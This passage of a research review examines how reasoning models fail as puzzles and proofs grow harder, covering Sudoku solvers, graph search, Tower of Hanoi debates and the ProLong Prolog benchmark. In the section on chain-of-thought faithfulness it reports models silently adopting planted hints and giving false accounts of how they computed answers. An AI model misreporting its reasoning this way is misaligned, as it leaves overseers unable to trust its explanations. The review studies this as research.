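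Ren and Liu also tracked the hidden state at each step. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as if each step improved the answer a little. But on a single puzzle, the error typically stays level for many steps and then drops suddenly to zero, or never drops. During the level stretch, the state often hovers near a false fixed point, where the answer is wrong but further steps barely change it. In one puzzle they mapped, starting the state closer to the true fixed point led to the solution in one or two steps, while starting closer to the false one could trap the model permanently.

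Ren and Liu suggest why such traps exist. Suppose each surplus digit in a row, column or box of the Sudoku grid counts as one conflict, so a row with two 7s adds one. Around the false fixed point they examined, most small changes increased the number of conflicts, and the direct path to the solution first passed through grids with slightly more conflicts. A process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck there, but Ren and Liu think it would be premature to say that HRM works this way.

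If the starting point decides whether a run gets stuck, a different one may help. They tried relabelling the digits (turning every 1 into a 4, for example), which leaves the logic of the puzzle unchanged. They also ran ten versions of the model saved at different points in training. Each time, they took the majority answer among the runs that finished. The table shows the percentage of hard Sudokus solved.

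| Attempts at each puzzle | Original training | Easier puzzles mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten saved versions of the model | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

A procedure that followed the rules of Sudoku would do equally well whichever symbols stood for the digits. HRM often solved one version of a puzzle and not another, although its training data had included transformed puzzles. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning. The benefit of repeated attempts is weak evidence for this, since many sound search methods also restart from a new point when they get stuck. The 96.9% figure also comes from a vote over many runs, and a single run of the best-trained model failed on two in five hard Sudokus.

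HRM found the best path in 74.5% of 30-by-30 mazes. Its failures had a different mix of causes here. False fixed points were rare, and most failures came from the instability seen on the simple Sudokus. The multiple-run methods raised accuracy to 93.3%.

### What other studies of the same model found

HRM gets its name from two modules that update at different speeds, one supposedly for planning and one for detail. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that this hierarchy adds little. A single module with the same total number of layers did about as well in less than half the running time. They also found that HRM did best on Sudoku when it always ran for the maximum number of steps. Always running the maximum makes sense for hard puzzles, but on Ren and Liu's simple ones the extra steps spoil the answer.

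Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, altered the model's hidden state to see which parts matter. On Sudoku, erasing the slower module's state at the first step lowered per-cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and erasing it at the last step lowered accuracy by 26.0. Freezing that state early in the run reduced accuracy by 9.1 points, but freezing it halfway through reduced accuracy very little. When they swapped in the state from a different puzzle, the output shifted towards that puzzle's digits. They conclude that the model gradually refines a solution specific to the puzzle.

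The two sets of results are compatible, although this one sounds like the opposite of guessing. Rodrigues and Kang report averages over hundreds of puzzles, and Ren and Liu had already found that the average improves smoothly while performance on individual puzzles improves in sudden jumps. The average is smooth because the jumps happen at different times.

Rodrigues and Kang's more general result concerns *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal state. Their probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule, but the researchers found no sign that HRM depended on this information. When they removed the direction in the state that a probe relied on, performance changed no more than when they removed a random direction.

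They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40, a difference well within chance. When they retrained the model by tracing errors back through the steps, the drops were much larger but again nearly identical, at 29.64 and 29.63 points. The features matter, but ranking them by activity doesn't identify the most important ones. Other rankings might work better, and a 27-million-parameter puzzle solver may be organized quite differently from a language model.

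### The search algorithm that transformers learn on graphs

None of these studies recovered HRM's procedure as a list of operations. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) did this for small transformers trained to search graphs. Each problem lists one-way links between numbered points, along with a start and a goal, and the model has to name the next point on a route to the goal. Simple proofs have the same structure, with rules such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice has fur" as the links and a chain of deductions as the route.

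The measure of difficulty is *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps the model must search ahead to tell the right branch from a wrong one. Most random graphs need only one or two steps. A model trained on them was nearly perfect on new random graphs but got only 26% right at a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues therefore wrote a generator that spreads lookahead evenly and makes simple shortcuts useless. Models trained on its graphs were nearly perfect at every lookahead in the trained range.

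To recover the algorithm, they proceeded as follows.

1. Change one attention weight at a time, and note which changes affect the answer, directly or through later layers.
2. For each weight that matters, alter parts of the input to find out what information it depends on.
3. Link these operations into chains that run from the input to the answer.

The chains fit a method that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. For each point, the model stores a set of points reachable from it. At each layer, it merges this set with the set of a point at its edge. If 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, the set for 1 now includes 5. The model does this for all points at once, and a set can double in size at every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 points. This is a correct way to search a graph, and it resembles solving parity by combining instructions in pairs.

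The most useful comparison for a tester involves a model trained only on lookaheads up to 12. The table gives, in percent, the model's accuracy and the share of 100 examples at each lookahead in which the researchers found the path-merging algorithm.

| Lookahead | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 96 | 84 | 67 | 53 | 49 |
| Algorithm found | 97 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 92 | 84 |

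At a lookahead of 17, the method found the path-merging algorithm in nine out of ten examples, but the model got only about half the answers right. In an untrained model, the method found the algorithm in at most 5% of examples, so it doesn't find path merging everywhere. It counts the algorithm as present if information about every point on the route reaches the output through an unbroken series of merges, which can happen even when the model chooses the wrong next point.

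Saparov and colleagues attribute the failure to inefficient merging. In about 20% to 35% of its merges, the model didn't combine the largest sets available. Training didn't discourage this, because the model had more layers than it needed for searches of up to 12 steps. The explanation is plausible, but measuring this rate would not have warned of the failure, because it was only slightly lower in a model that was trained on lookaheads up to 20 and rarely failed.

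Models also become less likely to learn the algorithm as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer model at each of several maximum graph sizes, from 8 points to 50, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum rose. Larger models did not learn it more reliably on graphs of up to 31 points. Letting models write out their search step by step did not remove the difficulty either. They suggest that standard training won't teach larger models to search robustly, but their largest model had about 60 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.

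### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Researchers have also traced some computations in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best-known example, the sum 36 + 59. The model works on it along parallel paths. One path estimates the answer as near 92. Another looks up the last digit in what amounts to a memorized table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

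The lookup uses a memorized table of single-digit sums, like the one people learn, rather than a memorized answer to this particular sum. The same component is active in very different settings, such as working out the year of a journal from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the component for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the table. This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because it shows that the component affects the answer predictably.

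The finding doesn't show what happens with longer numbers. A last digit of 5 leaves 85, 95 and 105 as candidates, and the model picks the one nearest its estimate, so the estimate has to be within five of the true sum. That is manageable for two-digit numbers, but for ten-digit numbers the same scheme would need an estimate within five of a sum in the billions, or a separate way to work out the middle digits. Only tests or tracing on longer sums could show whether the model can do either.

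The model's account of how it had added was wrong. It learned to explain addition largely from text in which people explain it, and it learned to add by a different process, so its explanation need not match how it adds. But it wrote this account after answering, and steps written before the answer might be better evidence of its method, because the model can use them to reach the answer.

### Written steps as evidence

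Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not explain a model's answer unless someone has checked it. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasons given, and the chain must not leave out anything important. They also want the steps to be logically sound, though a model that reasons badly could still describe its reasoning accurately.

In many documented cases, a model's written steps don't show how it reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers planted an answer in the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In other cases, a model miscalculates a quantity and later uses the correct value without comment, so the written steps can't be how it got the answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, most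 of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. It classified 21.7% as relying on the written steps as a true account of the model's computation.

They also present the opposing view, that a model can't solve hard problems without writing out intermediate results, so the steps are part of the computation. They accept that this may be true for some tasks and want researchers to check it task by task. If it is true, written steps would be most informative on hard problems. That makes testing difficult, because testers want to use easy problems to predict what will happen on hard ones, and the model may not need its steps on easy problems at all.

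A direct way to check whether a model relies on a step in its written reasoning is to delete or change the step and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that step. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write itself.

The length of a chain of thought is also poor evidence, though people often assume that a model writes more when a problem needs more work. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with a transformer of about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a record of every operation that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had performed to solve it. The model learned to write such a record and then a path, and it solved 80% of new mazes from the same generator. The length of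 its record roughly matched the number of operations A\* needed on these mazes, but not on mazes from a very different generator.

Palod and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids with no walls, and it found a valid path in only five. On some it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. Like HRM with nearly complete Sudokus, the model failed on problems that look trivial to a person. In the training mazes, exactly one route connects any two cells, while an empty grid has many, so these grids were far from anything in training. The result is a reason to be careful when interpreting the length of reasoning in commercial models, but the study didn't test any.

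### Warning signs in the text

A model's written steps can be useful even if they don't describe its computation. Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, looked for patterns in these steps that predict failure. The model had to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. It can prove that such an assignment exists by giving one, but to prove that none exists, it has to rule out every possibility. The researchers labelled each sentence of the model's reasoning by its role, such as trying an assignment, checking a condition or backtracking, and measured how the roles followed one another.

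Sourav and Balwani found that wrong solutions to solvable problems tended to repeat the same kinds of operation. Their clearest comparison was between failures by Llama3-8B and successes by Qwen3-14B on the same problems. There, the wrong solutions were also about half as long and began to conclude earlier, but they mentioned about as many of the problem's conditions as the right ones. These differences partly reflect the two models' styles, since the wrong solutions were no longer shorter when Sourav and Balwani compared Llama3-8B with the larger Llama3-70B instead.

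A detector based on these patterns flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong solutions before the final answer, typically 23 sentences ahead. It flagged 78.2% for OLMo2-13B but only 35.7% for Llama3-70B, the largest model. Sourav and Balwani don't report how often it also flagged correct solutions. Without that figure, the percentages mean little, because a detector that flagged every solution would score 100%.

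On problems with no solution, the models usually claimed that one existed. They kept trying assignments when they should have looked for a contradiction. The detector could recognize this from the full text, even with the sentences about the answer removed, but it did little better than chance when given only the text before the answer.

Sourav and Balwani used this diagnosis to design a remedy. They told Llama3-70B to split such problems into cases and look for contradictions, and its accuracy on them rose from 13.3% to 85.0%, compared with 10.0% when it was only asked to try again. This is good evidence that the model could produce a different kind of argument when prompted, but weaker evidence that it could now solve the problems. Every problem in the experiment was unsolvable and only the verdict was scored, so a prompt that merely made the model more inclined to answer "no solution"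 would also have raised its accuracy.

### How far inspection reaches in large models

The most detailed methods are the hardest to apply to large models. The number of runs that Saparov and colleagues' method requires grows with the number of layers and the square of the input length. Their six-layer model with 128 input tokens needs about 98,000 runs for each example and each altered feature. A model with 100 layers and an input of 10,000 tokens would need ten billion. Barez and colleagues note that methods that need less computation, such as probes, scale better but give coarser or only correlational results. The HRM probes show that such results can be misleading.

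The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that researchers can inspect selected computations in a large model. But it covers individual prompts, and a chain of thought may run to thousands of words. When Anthropic presented this work, it acknowledged that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that a full understanding of a model could make it possible to predict its behavior on unfamiliar data, but describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

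For now, inspecting a model is most useful for deciding what to test. Ren and Liu tried nearly complete Sudokus because HRM's training method relied on an assumption about what happens after the model finds a solution. Similarly, a tester who knows that a sorting model can't separate close numbers can try lists of consecutive numbers. In both cases, the model's wrong answers confirmed the fault, rather than its internals.

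Inspection may also help developers choose between models. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers. For each class of object, they extracted the *circuit*, the small part of the network responsible for recognizing it, and compared circuits across styles of picture. A classifier scored well if its circuits were similar for the same class in different styles and different for different classes. The ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures of internal similarity. The method needs no examples or answers from the unfamiliar style, which would be valuable for reasoning problems too hard for anyone to check. But the researchers tested it only on images, and developers can't use a ranking to predict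 how hard a problem must be before the model likely to generalize best fails.

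## General-purpose models on problems of increasing difficulty

Nobody can yet trace a whole chain of reasoning inside a large commercial model, so researchers mostly test these models from outside, making a problem larger step by step and noting where the answers go wrong. Scores nearly always fall as the problem grows, but researchers disagree about why. The model may never have learned the procedure, it may follow the right procedure but make an error at some step, or it may use the procedure on small problems and guess on large ones.

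### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of this kind started a public argument in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The team distrusted the usual mathematics tests, because models may have seen the problems in training. (Models did worse on a 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better.) They chose four puzzles whose size they could set, and wrote programs to check every move:

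- Tower of Hanoi: the solver moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colors, and swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
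- Blocks World: the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which answers more directly. Each model had about 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the puzzle and the model, both kinds scored zero.

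Reasoning models wrote out more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse. On still larger puzzles they wrote less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models failed at about the same sizes as before. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed "generalizable reasoning capabilities".

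### Objections, replies and reruns

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month with a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that models could not have written out the largest solutions within the 64,000-token output limit. At ten tokens per move, that limit has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one.

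The limit on output length doesn't explain the collapse, because most models failed before nine disks, where a full solution needs only about 5,000 tokens. The corrected version of Lawsen's comment concedes this but argues that models choose to stop early, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Choosing to stop could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not a wrong move. In Apple's tests, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues reported these figures in a revised version of their paper, which also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

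Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs. The original study mistakenly counted the models' failures on these puzzles against them, and the revised version leaves those puzzles out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most of the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

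Lawsen also argued that writing out a long list of moves is a poor test of reasoning, because each move in Tower of Hanoi is easy for anyone who knows the method. When Lawsen asked four models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, their programs were nearly always right, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. The programs show that the models can state the method, but not that they use it when they write out moves. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition but added in a different way.

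In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed with about eight or more disks, so the length of a single answer was not the main problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

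The results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, so every actor always has their own agent present. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but they all follow the same simple pattern. A boat for three has no room for two pairs, so the solver has to search for a less regular solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty here, as the number of digits was for the truncated carry.

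### A perfect method with rare slips

Random slips could produce the same collapse in a model that knows the right method. As with the long sums described earlier, if slips are independent and the model never recovers from one, its chance of completing N moves is pᴺ, where p is its chance of getting a single move right. The table gives the chance of completing all the moves for Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
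|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that uses a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move with 99.9% reliability would solve 97% of puzzles with five disks but only 2% with twelve. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Falling accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a correct procedure.

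DeepSeek-R1's results on this puzzle fit the calculation quite well. It solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to a reliability of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it should solve nine disks about 3% of the time, and the probability that 25 attempts all fail is about 43%, so it is unsurprising that Shojaee and colleagues found no successes at nine disks. Early mistakes are also unsurprising, because a model that makes a mistake about once in 150 moves will usually make its first within a few hundred moves, however long the full solution is.

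Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the errors come from the randomness with which a model picks each word. They set R1's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next token, and it still failed at eight disks. But this doesn't rule out slips, because a model can lose track of a disk at the same point every time. The test also amounts to little more than one attempt per size, since each number of disks has only one starting position and a model at temperature zero should give essentially the same answer each time.

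Other findings from the same study fit the calculation less well. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the ten smallest disks to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the ten-disk solution. A model with a fixed reliability per move should get equally far on both. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with twelve, so the larger puzzle made it less reliable on identical moves.

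Failures on River Crossing are even harder to explain as rare slips. A model that made each move correctly 99% of the time would complete 11 moves in about 90% of attempts. Shojaee and colleagues include a transcript in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet misapplies the rule about actors and agents in a puzzle with only two pairs, rejecting several legal positions and then accepting an illegal one. These errors look like a misunderstanding of the rule.

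The experiment in which models were given a solution method is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that already knows how to solve Tower of Hanoi gains nothing from being told the method. For Checker Jumping, the method was to try each legal move and back up from dead ends, so a model that followed it still had to search for the solution.

### Tests of long execution

To separate slips in execution from missing knowledge, researchers can give a model the whole plan and test only whether it carries it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

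When models answered without written reasoning, all but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Earlier mistakes did not directly cause this fall, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

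They tested two possible causes by giving models invented histories with a chosen share of wrong totals. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which showed that a model's own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. Reasoning models could also carry out many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it wrote no reasoning, while R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

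Small gains in reliability per step can greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. If errors are independent and each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would add only 0.9 percentage points to the score.

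Sinha and colleagues think the models Apple tested failed in the same way. They argue that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves. This is weak evidence, because a faulty procedure can also start correctly, as the truncated carry does. Their own experiment shows only that models can make mistakes while carrying out a correct plan, and that the best ones in 2025 could repeat a simple step thousands of times.

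*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about Tower of Hanoi. Its system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. MAKER used separate model calls for each move and gave each call only the information needed for that move. The calls voted on the move, and the system accepted an answer when it led every other by a set margin of k votes. It also discarded responses with warning signs such as a wrong format.

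If a model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by k votes gives the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the vote is wrong about once in a million moves, so the whole solution has a 34% chance of being perfect. With a lead of four votes, the chance is 99%. Small models without long reasoning were good enough for this method.

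Voting removes random slips, but if a model always made the same mistake in some position, its copies would agree on the mistake. MAKER's success therefore shows that the models had no such consistent fault in any position on the route. It does not show that one model could plan and keep track of the whole solution, because the system divided the work into single moves and passed the position from one call to the next. *LEAD* (2026) records each move and the resulting position separately on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so researchers can tell whether a model chose a wrong move or misjudged the result of a right one.

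Assuming fixed, independent errors gives only a baseline for longer and less regular tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33.0% expected at a fixed error rate. Average success across the ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while a single model starting at that average would have fallen to about 34% at a fixed error rate. This comparison is rough because the models differ widely, but it gives little support to a general rule that models do worse than the baseline on long tasks.

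According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes does better than the baseline formula predicts, and an agent whose mistakes lead to others can do worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. A score below the baseline therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a procedure. To find out, testers have to check which steps fail and whether the model gets them right when it starts from a correct position.

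### ProLong

A test from October 2026, ProLong, measures logical deduction in newer models. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) describe it in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Prolog is a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. One of their examples concerns access to a company's computers:

- An employee may access a system if the employee has approval for it and has completed training.
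- Approval requires an authorized system and a verified employee.
- Verification requires a background check, and a background check requires a confirmed identity.

The task in this example is to decide whether we can prove, from facts about Alice and the HR system, that she may use it. The longest chain passes through four rules, so the depth is four. The test itself uses meaningless names, so knowledge of offices doesn't help. Each conclusion has exactly one rule, and no rule leads back to itself, so the solver never has to choose between rules or back up from a dead end.

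The researchers generated 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program came with one provable query and one that they had made unprovable by altering a single fact, for a total of 2,400 problems. They confirmed every answer with a standard Prolog interpreter, which needed about half a second for the largest programs, so ProLong contains no mislabeled items like Apple's impossible river crossings.

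All eight models, released between February and April 2026, were almost perfect at shallow depths. Beyond depth 10, most were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to depth 16 but scored only 67% at depth 20.

A proof of depth 20 has far more than 20 steps, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains. Most rules have two or more conditions, and each condition can have rules of its own, so the proof branches. The table gives the median size of the programs. The last column gives the number of different relations a program uses, which is roughly the number of conditions a complete proof has to establish.

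| Depth | Tokens in the program | Conditions to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 351 | 21 |
| 10 | 2,543 | 229 |
| 16 | 17,059 | 1,557 |
| 20 | 45,870 | 4,255 |
| 22 | 62,071 | 5,604 |

Rare mistakes could therefore produce GPT-5.5's score. Suppose a model works through the whole proof, overlooks a fact once in every 4,000 conditions, and answers "unprovable" whenever something seems to be missing. At depth 20 it would prove about 34% of the provable queries and get all the unprovable ones right, for an overall score of 67%. The curve alone doesn't establish Al-Negheimish and colleagues' conclusion that the models have not learned a robust way to carry out such proofs.

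### The drift towards "unprovable"

As depth increased, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 answered "unprovable" more often, and by depths 16 to 18 they rarely answered "provable". GPT-5.5 had a milder bias toward "unprovable". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91 of the 100 unprovable queries right and 97 of the 100 provable ones wrong. Its overall accuracy was therefore at most 47%, but it would have scored very well on a test made up mostly of unprovable queries.

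Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on "no" when a proof becomes too long to follow. Careless mistakes would also push the answers toward "no". A proof fails if even one condition seems to be missing, so overlooking any fact can turn a "yes" into a "no". To wrongly answer "yes", a model has to miss the one real gap among thousands of conditions.

The researchers then checked whether the models had identified the missing fact. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times, but it identified the missing fact in only 34 of these cases. In 21 it gave something provable as the reason, in 15 its argument was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave only the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the missing fact in just 11% of its correct "unprovable" answers. Counting only right answers would therefore greatly overestimate how often the models found the missing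 fact.

The figure of 34 is a little uncertain. OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model may have found some gaps that the summary leaves out. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 itself judge the reasons and checked a tenth of its judgments by hand. Of the 55 answers that named a specific obstacle, 62% named the right one. Random slips could account for many of the others, since a model that overlooks facts will sometimes stop at a false gap before it reaches the real one.

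GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per condition, too few to write out even a terse proof. The number of conditions grows about 25-fold between depths 10 and 22, but the models wrote only modestly more. They may have checked some conditions without writing them down.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues capped answers at 64,000 tokens, or 82,000 for the Qwen models, and acknowledge that a higher cap might raise accuracy. The cap clearly affected the two Qwen3.5 models, which often ran out of tokens even at depth ten. A full written proof at depth 22 would also have exceeded the cap if each condition took 12 tokens. But the stronger models stopped far short of it, much as Apple's reasoning models had.

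### Separating depth from length

Deeper ProLong programs are also longer, so a model might do worse on them only because it has trouble finding facts in a long text. In the first statistical analysis, length accounted for almost the whole decline, but the analysis could not reliably separate the effects of length and depth because the two were almost perfectly correlated (0.97).

Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 new programs of depth ten and asked about conclusions at different depths within each program. They gave the resulting 600 problems to four of the models, all with public weights. The table compares the models' average accuracy on these problems, in percent, with their results on the original programs, which are only as long as each query requires.

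| Depth of the query | Original programs | Same program at every depth (about 2,600 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

Program length and query depth both made queries harder, to a similar degree. Simple queries became harder in a longer program, and deeper queries were harder even when program length stayed the same. Varying only one of the two in a test would miss part of the problem.

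These figures also conflict with the idea that the models make independent errors at a fixed rate. A depth 0 query only requires finding one fact, and in the longer programs the four models got 14.5% of these queries wrong on average. If every lookup failed that often, the models would almost never complete a proof with more than 200 conditions and would score 50% at depth ten, but they scored 68.3%. Averaging may exaggerate the mismatch, since Qwen3.5-4B was much weaker than the other three. Still, something other than the number of lookups determines which queries fail.

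### Puzzles, machines and grammars

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, among them GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. Success on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

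Utsho and colleagues propose that performance should decline gradually if a model uses a real algorithm and collapse abruptly if it matches patterns. This test doesn't work for Tower of Hanoi. As the table of moves above shows, a model that follows a correct method and executes each move with 99.9% reliability would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles but only 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for compounding errors, but still treat the collapse as a sign of brittle reasoning.

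*MechReasoner*, by Gusicuma and Freitas (2026), tests nine models on 1,120 questions about simple machines, which are described by whether quantities rise, fall or stay constant rather than by exact numbers. For example, models must work out which combinations of component states are possible, or whether a repair would work in every possible outcome. GPT-5.5 answered 76.1% of the least complex questions correctly and 38.0% of the most complex. The other eight models also did worse on the most complex questions.

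A conventional program that read the same prompts solved all 1,120 problems, so each prompt contained enough information. The decline also remained after Gusicuma and Freitas allowed for the length of the questions and answers. But they counted an answer as correct only if every part of it was right, so errors compound. On the questions about possible states, GPT-5.5 got 98.4% of the individual judgments right but only 79.7% of the complete answers. An answer made up of fourteen independent judgments, each with a 98.4% chance of being right, would be completely right almost exactly that often. The lower figure therefore doesn't measure the share of such problems whose principles the model understood.

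The best evidence that models change their method on harder problems comes from tests using grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models could tell if a grammar could produce a particular string. It used 200 randomly generated grammars, with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The models dated from April 2025 or earlier. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 70.4% overall, compared with 50% for guessing, and was near chance on the largest grammars.

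A standard algorithm for this problem needs about eight times as much work when the string is twice as long. The models' answers grew longer much more slowly, peaked at about a tenth of the token limit, and then became shorter. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, these models usually tried to build the string from the rules. On longer strings, they increasingly guessed from clues such as the string's length.

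Here the models could start the right procedure and often completed it on small problems, but they stopped using it on larger ones. Neither a missing procedure nor a constant rate of errors describes this well. The direct evidence covers only the GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their answers shorten in the same way, and Petty and colleagues infer from this that they also guess. That is plausible, but the length of a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it computes.

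### Open problems solved, routine problems failed

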